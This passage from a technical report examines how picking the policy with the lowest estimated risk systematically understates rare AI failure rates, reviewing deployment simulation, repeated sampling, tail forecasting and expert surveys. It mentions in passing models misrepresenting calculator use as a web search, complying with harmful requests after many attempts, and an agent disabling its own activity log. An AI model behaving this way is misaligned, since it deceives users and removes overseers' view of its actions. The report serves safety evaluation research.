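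The formula for normal errors puts the understatement at $c_k/\sqrt{nr}$ of the true risk, where $nr$ is the expected number of failures per policy and $c_k$ is 1.87 for 20 policies. With 100 expected failures it predicts 19%, close to the actual 18%. With ten it predicts 59%, compared with an actual 54%, and with one it predicts 187%, which is impossible because an estimate can't fall below zero. The formula is usable when failures are plentiful, so it can be used to estimate how much testing is needed. Reducing the understatement to 10% of the true risk takes about 350 expected failures per policy. At a true risk of 1 in 10,000, that is 3.5 million runs per policy, or 70 million in total.

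The absolute scale suits a small pilot. If a developer plans 100 runs and each failure does little damage, understating the risk per run by 1 in 10,000 hardly matters. But expected harm is the risk per run multiplied by the number of runs and the damage per failure, and the number of runs or the damage can be very large. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts test sets of hundreds or thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that at a million queries a day, a risk of one in a million produces an average of one harmful output daily.

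A developer can also make bad decisions about safeguards when its risk estimate is too low by a large factor. Suppose each failure in the 20-policy example costs $1 million, and a monitoring system that would prevent half of them costs $10 million. Over a million runs, the system would prevent about $50 million in losses. A developer that believes its estimate of zero will not buy the system, because it expects no failures to prevent.

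### Unbiased estimates that are usually too low

Direct counting wastes most of its runs. As *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) puts it, the estimate is an average of many zeros and very few ones, if any. Importance sampling is the standard remedy. The team draws its test cases from a distribution $g$ in which failures are common, instead of the distribution $f$ that describes real use, and corrects for the difference by weighting each failure:

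$$\hat r=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,\mathbf 1[x_i\text{ fails}],\qquad w(x)=\frac{f(x)}{g(x)}.$$

In importance sampling, a case that is a thousand times more common in the test than in real use gets a weight of one thousandth. The estimate is unbiased as long as every failure possible in real use can also occur in the test. Importance sampling needs far fewer runs than counting failures if the test distribution $g$ is well chosen. With a badly chosen $g$, the estimate is still unbiased but nearly always too low.

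Suppose an agent can delete a customer's database for two reasons: it may misread an ambiguous instruction, or it may mishandle a garbled reply from a backup tool. The true risk is 10 in 100,000 per run, mostly from garbled replies. The team has thought hard about ambiguous instructions and hardly at all about backup tools, so its test cases look like this:

| Cause of failure | Probability per run in real use | Probability per run in the test | Weight |
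|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.00002 |
| Garbled reply | 9 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 90 |

In 10,000 test runs, the team sees about 5,000 failures from ambiguous instructions. There is a 99% chance that it sees none from garbled replies. If it sees none, its estimate is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true risk, with an apparent standard error of 1% of the estimate. In the other 1% of cases, a garbled reply turns up, and its weight of 90 raises the estimate to about 90 times the true risk. The average estimate over both cases equals the true risk.

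Choi and Glynn (2025) warn in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* that a badly designed sampler can produce many failures with moderate weights, and a reassuring sample variance, before it produces any from the region where failures are most probable in real use. For averages of many random quantities, they prove that such a sampler in effect estimates the probability of a smaller event contained in the one of interest. In the example, that smaller event is deletion through an ambiguous instruction.

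Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that the number of runs needed is often roughly $e^D$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the test distribution matches the distribution of real failures. For the database example, $e^D$ is about 195,000, but a test of that size would still miss the garbled replies 82% of the time. The rule works well when all real failures have similar weights, but here the two causes have very different weights. Beh and colleagues give an exact condition that also covers such cases. The number of runs must be large compared with the weight of a typical real failure divided by the true risk. In the example, a typical real failure comes from a garbled reply and has a weight of 90. Dividing that by the true risk of 0.0001 gives 900,000, so the team needs several million runs.

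Direct counting would have done better, since 10,000 ordinary runs have a 63% chance of including at least one real failure. Li and colleagues note that a poor sampler can be worse than direct counting, and the example shows this can happen even when half of all test runs end in failure.

Missing part of a rare outcome sometimes causes only a small error. In an example from *Towards zero variance estimators for rare event probabilities* (2011), a standard sampler estimated the probability that the average of 100 random numbers is above 0.28 or below −0.28. It concentrated on the upper side and missed the lower one, giving an estimate of 0.01074 when the true value is about 0.0112. The error was only 4% because the lower side was far less likely. But nobody can tell from the estimate alone how much of the probability the sampler missed.

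Selection makes this kind of error likely to determine which policy the developer chooses. Suppose the agent is one of 20 policies. The other 19 have a true risk of 5 in 100,000, and their tests cover all the ways they fail, so their estimates are close to that figure. The agent with the neglected backup tool is twice as dangerous, but it has the lowest estimate 99% of the time. In the rare cases when the test finds the garbled replies, the estimate is far too high and the developer rejects the agent. The estimator is unbiased only because these high estimates balance the low ones, but the developer chooses the agent only when its estimate is too low.

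### Severity with heavy tails

The same lopsidedness appears when failures are common enough to count but differ greatly in severity. In many kinds of disaster, a few extreme events cause much of the total damage, so a sample that lacks them underestimates the average damage.

A Pareto distribution is a common model for such losses. Suppose the probability that an incident's severity exceeds $s$ is $s^{-1.1}$, for $s$ of at least 1. The true mean is 11. One incident in 1,000 has a severity above 534, and these incidents contribute 53% of the mean. If a team scores 1,000 simulated incidents, there is a 37% chance that none of them is that severe, and in those cases the sample mean averages 5.1. If the team scores 1,000 incidents for each of 20 policies with this same distribution, at least one sample will almost certainly contain no incident that severe, so the lowest of the 20 sample means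 will nearly always be less than half the true mean. In this example, 1,000 incidents give about as little information about mean severity as a test with one expected failure gives about failure frequency.

Records of war show a gap of similar size. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) compares the average number of casualties in recorded conflicts with a "shadow mean", calculated by fitting a curve to the tail of the distribution. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) uses this name for the population mean because it is not immediately visible in the data. When the comparison included smaller conflicts, the shadow mean was almost three times the sample mean. In another version of the calculation, the ratio ranged from 1.6 to 7.5. These ratios depend on the fitted curve and on an assumed upper limit to casualties, so the size of the gap is less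 certain than its direction.

The problem is worse for hazards whose mean loss is infinite, which happens when the tail index (the exponent in the Pareto formula, 1.1 in the example) is 1 or less. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) reports published tail indices between 0.6 and 1.5 for earthquake losses and around 0.7 for some wind catastrophes. An analyst can restore a finite mean by assuming a maximum possible loss, but the estimated mean depends heavily on that assumption. Nobody has enough data to estimate a tail index for AI catastrophes.

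Some decision makers want a measure that gives the worst losses even more weight than the mean does. Entropic risk is one such measure. For a loss $\ell$ and a degree of risk aversion $\alpha>0$, it is

$$\rho_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\log E\bigl[e^{\alpha\ell}\bigr].$$

The exponential makes large losses count disproportionately, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero the measure becomes the ordinary mean. To estimate the measure from data, analysts replace the expectation with a sample average. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (Sadana, Delage and Georghiou, 2024) shows that this estimate is too low on average, even for a single option. This again follows from Jensen's inequality, since the logarithm is concave and the average of the logarithm is therefore below the logarithm of the average. Choosing the option with the lowest estimate adds a second bias, the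 optimizer's curse.

The first bias grows with risk aversion. In one example, an insurer's losses follow a gamma distribution with a mean of 2.4, and the true entropic risk for $\alpha=2$ is about 3.3. The gamma distribution does not have heavy tails, but $e^{\alpha\ell}$ can, and then a few of the largest losses dominate the average. The more risk-averse insurers substantially underestimated their risk even with 500 observations.

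Sadana and colleagues also tested several standard estimators on three projects whose losses differed only in scale, using 1,000 data sets of 10,000 observations each. The estimates were well below the true risk for the two projects with the larger losses. One of the estimators was the Optimizer's Information Criterion of Iyengar and colleagues, which is designed to correct the optimizer's curse but assumes roughly normal errors. Another, leave-one-out cross-validation, is provably not too low on average, and in this test its average was too high, but it was still below the true value in more than 75% of the data sets.

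A risk estimator that is too high on average can still be too low most of the time, and someone comparing several policies will tend to pick one of the underestimates. Adding the same safety margin to every estimate does not reliably fix this. *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) examines the equivalent correction for estimated values, subtracting a fixed amount from the sample mean, and finds it inadequate when tails are heavy because a single outlier can shift the mean so much.

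A uniform margin also cannot correct the ranking. In the three-project test, the shortfall was largest where the potential losses were largest, which makes dangerous options look closer to safe ones than they are. This can affect decisions as well as reported figures. In a study of insurance contracts, Sadana and colleagues found that an insurer that tuned its pricing model on uncorrected estimates could end up with significantly higher risk on new data than one that first corrected for the missing extreme losses. Their correction fits a distribution, with special attention to its tail, and measures the bias using samples simulated from it. One version removed much of the bias, while another overestimated the risk.

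## How well current tests measure rare misbehaviour

Nobody knows the true rate of a catastrophic failure, so the failure rates in the examples so far were invented. For milder misbehaviour, such as producing banned content or lying about what a search returned, researchers can approximate the true rate by counting failures in very large samples. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 tried estimates that take less work or can be made earlier, and checked at least some of them against such counts. The errors in these estimates suggest what would happen if a developer used the same methods to choose the safest of several policies.

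### Replaying real conversations

Before OpenAI releases a model, it can take conversations that people had with the previous one and see how the new model would have replied. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. The team draws a random sample of user messages from recent traffic, each with the conversation that led up to it.
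2. The candidate model writes a new reply to each message.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Another model grades each reply for every tracked kind of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies becomes the forecast.

After the release, the team grades real traffic the same way and compares the two rates. The study tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour across about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It excludes business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe ordinary chat.

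The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published accuracy figures use these later forecasts.

#### Size and direction of the errors

OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The individual rates published for GPT-5.4 give the same median. According to the summary, the largest errors can be roughly ten times larger. The worst for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this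 as a search. The forecast was 1.7 in 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2.

Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, twelve were too low, seven were too high and one was right. All five errors larger than a factor of 2 were underestimates, while the largest overestimate was a factor of 1.5. Underestimates are worse than overestimates for a developer looking for the lowest estimate. If the simulation understates the rate for one of several candidates by a factor of 21, that candidate will look safest unless another really is about 20 times safer.

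Even the typical error is large enough to matter. If errors are independent between candidates and normal on a logarithmic scale, a median error of a factor of 1.5 implies a standard deviation of 0.60 in natural logarithms. With ten equally risky candidates, the lowest estimate is then typically too low by a factor of $e^{1.54\times0.60}$, or about 2.5.

Some of the error is probably shared across releases, which would reduce the optimizer's curse. The simulation underestimated the rate of harassment for all three releases it forecast, by factors of 1.8, 1.9 and 1.7. Because these factors are so similar, the error hardly affects a comparison between releases.

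Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to the simulated environment. They had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so any remaining difference from real traffic had to come from the simulation. They calculate that the largest error would have been about 2.5 with a perfect environment. They have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause, a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that served real users.

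Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because their next step depends on files and services that keep changing. The team had a language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. This model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool calls. When a second model tried to tell simulated sessions from real ones, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

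#### Choosing between releases

The published results also show how well the simulation would choose the safer of two models. For nine kinds of banned content, the team used it to predict whether each new release would do better or worse than the one before, and it was right in 20 of 27 comparisons. When the actual rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, it was right in 12 of 13, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult test prompts that OpenAI normally reports. A developer doesn't know in advance which differences are that large, so 20 of 27 is the better guide to a choice made before release.

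The one mistake among the 13 large changes is a clear case of the optimizer's curse. These are the rates of banned sexual content per 100,000 replies:

| | Simulated rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 56.2 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.8 | 88.7 |

A developer choosing the model with the lower simulated rate would have picked GPT-5.2. The simulation understated that model's rate by 50.9 per 100,000, and the regret from choosing it would have been 35.7 per 100,000. The estimate for GPT-5.1 was nearly right, and GPT-5.2 looked safer only because its estimate was far too low.

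Applying the same rule to all 27 comparisons gives a milder result. The releases it picks have an average simulated rate of 17.9 per 100,000 and an average actual rate of 23.7, so the estimates are 24% too low. For the releases it rejects, the estimates are 14% too low. Most of the gap therefore comes from the simulation's general tendency to underestimate, and selection adds to it. The average regret is 3.2 per 100,000, nearly all of it from sexual content. These releases came out one after another and were never rival candidates, so the figures only illustrate what selection might do.

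Simulation is least useful when the candidates are similar. For GPT-5.4, the baseline was a guess that every rate would stay where it was under GPT-5.2. The simulation beat this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Among the categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, it did better in 8 of 11. A developer comparing several slightly different versions of one model is closer to the case where rates change little.

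Outside auditors don't have access to recent private conversations. When the team replayed 100,000 public ones from 2023 and 2024 instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the simulation picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time.

#### The detection floor

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Behaviour at that rate would appear about once on average in the sample from an earlier release, and often not at all.

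The simulation can fail to distinguish between releases when the rate of misbehaviour is close to the lowest it can measure. For extremist content, it forecast the same rate for all three releases, 1.3 in 100,000, which corresponds to two or three bad replies in 200,000. The actual rates were 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 in 100,000, so the worst release was nearly six times as bad as the best.

The lowest detectable rate is higher for misbehaviour that nobody has thought of yet. The team assumed that its audit would detect any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 real conversations, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. The audit has a 95% chance of catching them all only if each occurs at a rate of at least about 1 in 35,000 (2.86 in 100,000). A behaviour at that rate would appear an average of 20 times in the 700,000 conversations.

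So far, little evidence supports the assumption about the audit. Calculator hacking was the only new misbehaviour the team knew of in these releases. The audit found it in a retrospective test, but the behaviour was fairly common.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Deployment simulation takes one reply to each message, but a model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a harmful request the first time and comply on the five-hundredth. Angell and colleagues measured this with 313 harmful requests and five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They sampled 10,000 answers to each request and judged them with a trained classifier. For comparison, they also took a single "greedy" answer, which the model produces by always choosing the most probable next word.

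| Model | Requests answered harmfully, one greedy answer | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie on the greedy test. With a modest number of samples per request, Llama gives harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but with 1,000 samples it gives them to more. (The sentence reporting this calls the model "Llama-3.2-8B", apparently a misprint for Llama-3.1-8B.) The other nine pairs of models have the same order in both columns of the table.

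#### Why a ranking can reverse

Sampling luck isn't needed to explain a reversal like this. Let $q_i$ be the probability that a model answers request $i$ harmfully on any one attempt. With $N$ requests, the expected share that get at least one harmful answer in $m$ attempts is

$$H(m)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[1-(1-q_i)^m\bigr].$$

When $m$ is 1, this is the average of the $q_i$, and a few requests with high probabilities can dominate it. When $m$ is 1,000, any request with a probability much above 1 in 1,000 is almost certain to count, so a request with a probability of 1% counts about as much as one with a probability of 50%.

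Suppose there are 100 requests. Model X has a 50% chance of answering each of two requests harmfully, and a 1 in 100,000 chance for each of the other 98. Model Y has a 50% chance for one request and a 1 in 1,000 chance for each of the other 99. With one attempt at each request, X gives 1.0 harmful answers on average and Y gives 0.6, so Y looks safer. After 1,000 attempts at each request, X has answered about 3 of them harmfully at least once, and Y about 64.

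Each ranking suits a different situation. The developer should release Y if each person asks once and every harmful answer does the same damage, but X if one harmful answer is enough for a disaster and a determined person can keep asking. In the second situation, a developer that takes one answer per request will choose the wrong model, however many requests it tests, because $H(1)$ doesn't measure the risk from repeated attempts.

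This problem adds to that of selecting among noisy estimates. The earlier proofs assumed that each estimate equals the true risk on average, but an unbiased estimate of $H(1)$ can still be far too low for $H(1{,}000)$, by an amount that differs between models. In the example, the developer's estimate would be too low by a factor of about 100 for Y and 3 for X.

#### Getting the probabilities with fewer samples

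Taking 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests means generating over three million answers per model. Angell and colleagues reduced the work with importance sampling. They took answers from a modified copy of each model that produces harmful answers more often, and reweighted them to match the original model. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the modified copy that seemed likely to give the least variable estimates.

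This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling to give similar results. With 500 samples, for example, it could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

The check against direct sampling covered only requests for which at least one of 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful, so there is little evidence that the method is accurate for probabilities much below 1 in 10,000. It still produces estimates below that level. For one request, it estimated the probability of a harmful answer as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, 1.4 in 10 million for Llama-3.1-8B and zero for Qwen2.5-7B.

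The researchers then had another model reword each request in 25 ways with roughly the same meaning. For that same request, the highest estimates among the rewordings were 0.15% for Phi-4, 0.14% for Llama and 14% for Qwen. Qwen had looked safest on the original wording, but its highest estimate was about a hundred times the others'. The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the highest-scoring rewordings drew harmful answers sooner.

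Importance sampling will usually give estimates that are too low if the modified copy misses some way of failing, as in the database example. This is a problem when choosing a policy because each model has its own modified copy, so the errors are unlikely to be shared, and the model whose copy fits worst may well get the lowest estimate. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside auditors usually lack for commercial systems. The tests covered single questions to models that do not reason at length before answering.

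### Forecasting from the worst questions in a small test

Some questions are much more likely than others to draw a harmful answer, and a small test may contain none of the riskiest ones. Jones and colleagues used the riskiest questions in a small sample to predict how risky the worst questions in a much larger deployment would be. Their method relies on a pattern that the extreme values of random samples often follow.

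Let $p$ be the probability that a question draws the harmful behaviour, and let $Q(n)$ be the value of $p$ that one question in $n$ exceeds. The researchers convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. For the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score should fall roughly along a straight line. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test:

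$$\log\frac1n=a\,\psi(n)+b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}.$$

(The paper prints a minus sign before $b$ in the second formula, which doesn't follow from the first.) Converting the score back to a probability gives

$$-\log Q(n)=e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}.$$

Since $a$ is negative, the right-hand side shrinks as $n$ grows, and the probability for the worst question rises.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, one in 100 has a probability of misbehaviour above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The formula predicts that it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions, to about 2.7 for one question in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The worst question in a deployment of 100,000 would then have a probability of about 1.7%, far higher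 than for any question in the test.

#### Accuracy

The main tests used 19 dangerous substances and several Claude models, with 100 to 1,000 test questions. The researchers compared their forecasts, which fit a line to the top ten test questions, with much larger samples. They also compared them with a simpler forecast that fits a log-normal curve to all the test questions. The errors below are averages in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of 10.

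| Quantity forecast | Average error | Average error of the simpler forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst question | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of questions above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure if each question is asked once (1,000 test questions) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Forecasts for the worst question were within a factor of 10 in 72% of cases, and in 86% of cases when there were 900 test questions and a deployment of 90,000.

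The forecasts for the worst question were too low in only 34% of cases. Forecasts that are usually too high err on the side of caution, but choosing the policy with the lowest forecast can undo this. If ten policies are equally risky and each forecast has an independent 34% chance of being too low, the lowest forecast is too low 98% of the time.

Jones and colleagues also tested whether forecasts could identify which of two models for writing test questions would produce the most dangerous question for a given budget. Across 223 settings, the forecasts picked the right model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common winner. When the two actually differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time, which is still a high error rate for such a large difference. A developer choosing the safest policy would look for the lowest forecast instead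 of the highest, but would rely on the same kind of comparison.

#### What later work changed

Most of these forecasts used the probability of one fixed harmful text as a stand-in for the probability of any harmful answer, because it takes much less computation. A model can express the same harmful content in many ways, so the stand-in understates $p$, and could do so more for one model than another. Angell and colleagues instead used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst probabilities among the other 70%, and report that the predictions closely matched the estimates.

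Both studies assume that deployment will bring more questions of the same kind as the test. Deployment simulation uses real traffic, which makes that assumption easier to defend, but it doesn't extrapolate to rarer events. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could include more conversations where misbehaviour is likely and correct for this afterwards. That would combine the realism of replayed conversations with importance sampling's ability to measure rarer misbehaviour, but it would also introduce that method's skewed errors.

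### Multiplying conditional probabilities

Engineers have long estimated the chance of a structural failure by splitting the failure into a series of less extreme steps. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to language models with a method called RARETRAP, which requires only sending a model prompts and reading its answers.

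Let $F$ be the failure and let $F_1,F_2,\dots,F_{m-1}$ be milder events, each one containing the next, with $F$ inside the last. Then

$$P(F)=P(F_1)\,P(F_2\mid F_1)\cdots P(F\mid F_{m-1}).$$

The program draws 1,000 random prompts and scores each answer for severity. It keeps the 100 prompts with the most severe answers and generates variations on them, accepting only variations whose answers are at least as severe as the mildest answer in the kept group. It then takes the worst tenth of the new set and repeats the process until enough answers are severe enough to count as failures.

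One of the tests measured how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 produces an answer of at least 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A tenth of the first set of answers had at least 878 tokens. Among prompts that led to answers of that length, a tenth led to at least 1,719 tokens, and a tenth of those led to at least 8,118. In the last set, 33.5% of answers reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore $0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.335$, or 3.35 in 10,000, from 3,700 answers. A direct count of 3,700 answers would be expected to find about one that long.

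The method's advantage over direct counting grows as the failure gets rarer. Estimating a probability of one in a million takes six steps of one tenth each, or about 5,500 answers. If all the answers in each set were independent, the relative error would be about 23%, and direct counting would need around 18 million answers to match it. The real error is larger because the variations resemble the prompts they came from. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range they checked. In all four cases where they compared the method with direct counting, the average of five runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from counting.

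#### Dependence on the choice of prompts

RARETRAP makes its random prompts by picking points in the space that a small language model uses to represent words and converting each one into a string of 40 tokens. RARETRAP states that the resulting probabilities are not deployment rates, since people do not write prompts this way. It tests only for very long and very repetitive answers, which waste computing power but are far from catastrophic.

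Changing the small model changes which prompts are common, which moved some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude and could reverse a ranking. When each model received prompts made from its own vocabulary, the estimated probability of an extremely long answer was 1.9% for Mistral-7B and 30.5% for GPT-OSS-20B, so a developer would conclude that Mistral was 16 times safer. When both received prompts made from the vocabulary of Qwen3-0.6B, the estimates were 9.0% for Mistral and 1.8% for GPT-OSS, so the developer would conclude that Mistral was five times more dangerous.

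Eshra and colleagues recommend testing all the candidates on the same prompts. That makes the comparison fair for those prompts but doesn't establish that the model that looks safest on them would be safest for real users. The models' settings matter too. GPT-5.4 had an estimated probability of 1.3%, about 39 times that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the two ran at different levels of reasoning effort.

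Splitting a failure into steps also requires a score that rises as the failure approaches. If the failure is a 20,000-token answer, length works well because the answer must pass through every shorter length. But an agent that deletes a database may do nothing unusual beforehand. If its failures come from prompts unlike those that produce moderately bad behaviour, the program can end up testing only the wrong prompts and return an estimate that is much too low. A developer comparing several agents by this method would then tend to favour the one whose failures come without warning, because its risk is underestimated.

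### Detection floors and deployment scale

The four methods measure different things, so their limits are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Lowest frequency with reasonable support | What the frequency refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation, known misbehaviour | 1 in 200,000 | replies in ordinary chat |
| Deployment simulation, new misbehaviour | 1 in 35,000 | replies in ordinary chat |
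| Importance sampling | about 1 in 10,000 | answers to one particular request |
| Forecasts from the worst questions | 1 in 100,000, often wrong by a factor of 10 or more | questions of the same kind as the test |
| RARETRAP | about 1 in 4,000 | artificial prompts |

The developer in the first example of this report refused to release anything with a catastrophic risk above 4 in 1,000 a year. If its agent does a million independent runs a year, that limit is equivalent to 4 in a billion per run. The lowest floor in the table is 1,250 times higher than that. By the rule of three, the developer would need 750 million runs without a failure to show that one agent chosen in advance met the limit. For a chat service that answers a billion messages a day, the same annual limit is equivalent to about 1 catastrophe in 90 trillion messages, and the lowest floor is about 450 million times higher than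 that.

When every candidate's failure rate is far below the floor, tests will usually show no failures, so the developer has to choose on other grounds, as in the earlier example of 20 policies.

Developers can still use these measurements if the catastrophe requires a more common misbehaviour as a first step. Suppose an agent disables its own activity log in 1 run in 200,000, which is barely measurable. In a million runs it would do so about five times. Assuming there is no other route to catastrophe, the annual limit of 4 in 1,000 then holds if fewer than 1 in 1,250 of those incidents leads to one. None of the four methods estimates the fraction of incidents that lead to catastrophe, so the developer has to get it from a risk model or from experts.

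## Comparing policies by expert judgement

Governments have to compare rules for licensing, pausing or releasing AI systems largely on expert judgement, because they can't trial a law many times and count the disasters, as a developer can with an agent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* describes the institute's use of conditional policy forecasts, which estimate what would happen under a given policy, to identify the most promising policies. Anyone who picks the most promising policy from such forecasts is selecting on noisy estimates. How much the optimizer's curse matters depends on how large the experts' errors are and how much of the error is the same for every policy.

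### The spread of expert estimates

The experts' disagreement roughly indicates the size of their errors, because when two people give very different probabilities for the same event, at least one of them is badly wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 and describes it in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The 169 participants included specialists in particular threats and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate prediction. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) converted their forecasts of human extinction by 2100 into annual risks. The figures below are per million per year and exclude forecasts of exactly zero.

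| | Extinction from AI | Extinction from nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.012 | 0.090 |
| Median | 129 | 12.8 |
| 95th percentile | 5,930 | 517 |
| 95th percentile divided by 5th | 489,000 | 5,760 |

Over the whole period to 2100, the forecasts for AI range from about 1 in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. A normal distribution on a logarithmic scale with the same range would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of roughly 50. The 95th percentile is 46 times the median, but the median is about 11,000 times the 5th percentile, so the forecasts have a much longer tail on the low side. This is a problem when choosing the policy with the lowest estimate.

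The estimate also depends on how a team combines the forecasts. For AI extinction, the mean forecast is 1,200 per million, the median 129 and the geometric mean 55. A government that had the mean for one policy and the median for another could easily prefer the second for that reason alone. Seven of the 163 people who forecast AI extinction gave a risk of exactly zero. Grilo excluded those answers as unreasonable. Including even one of them would have made the geometric mean zero, regardless of the other forecasts.

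Discussion did little to narrow the gap between AI specialists and superforecasters. In the tournament, the median AI specialist put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. A later project brought sceptical and concerned forecasters together for a more structured exchange, but a gap of roughly 20 percentage points on existential catastrophe remained, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. These two groups were much closer on whether AI would have broader severe negative effects over the next thousand years, with medians of 30% and 40%.

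Track records haven't shown which group is right. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by 2025, and the two groups did about equally well on them overall. The experts' accuracy on those questions had no meaningful relationship with their long-term risk forecasts.

The wording of a question can matter as much as who answers it. When the institute asked members of the public to give the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million. An institute employee recalled in the discussion below *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that the size of the effect had surprised the whole team. If experts judge every policy in the same format, an effect like this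 will shift all the estimates together. But if a government takes its estimates for licensing and for a pause from surveys with different formats, the ranking of the two policies could depend on that difference.

Surveys also define catastrophe differently. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. The median chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a threshold between these, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Its 272 experts put the chance of an outcome that bad from dangerous AI capabilities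 at 21.5% within five years, assuming no new safeguards. These figures don't contradict one another, but policies can't be compared fairly if their risks are estimated using different definitions.

### Errors that multiply

Experts' estimates of catastrophic risk tend to differ by multiplicative factors, partly because many experts reach their estimates by multiplying probabilities, such as the probability that someone builds a dangerous system and the probability that it escapes control. Errors in these probabilities multiply too. If an estimate has four steps, each with an independent error of half an order of magnitude (roughly a factor of 3), the product has an error of a full order of magnitude.

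Write the estimate for policy $i$ as

$$\hat r_i=r_i\times10^{\varepsilon_i},$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, measured in orders of magnitude. If $k$ policies are equally risky and their errors are independent, the lowest $\varepsilon_i$ averages $-c_k\tau$, with the same $c_k$ as for ordinary normal errors. The lowest estimate is therefore typically too low by a factor of $10^{c_k\tau}$:

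| Equally risky policies | $\tau=0.5$ | $\tau=1$ | $\tau=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 13 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 35 | 1,200 |
| 100 | 18 | 320 | 100,000 |

If ten rules for releasing AI systems each had a true risk of 7%, and experts' errors had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the rule that looked safest would typically have an estimated risk of 0.2%.

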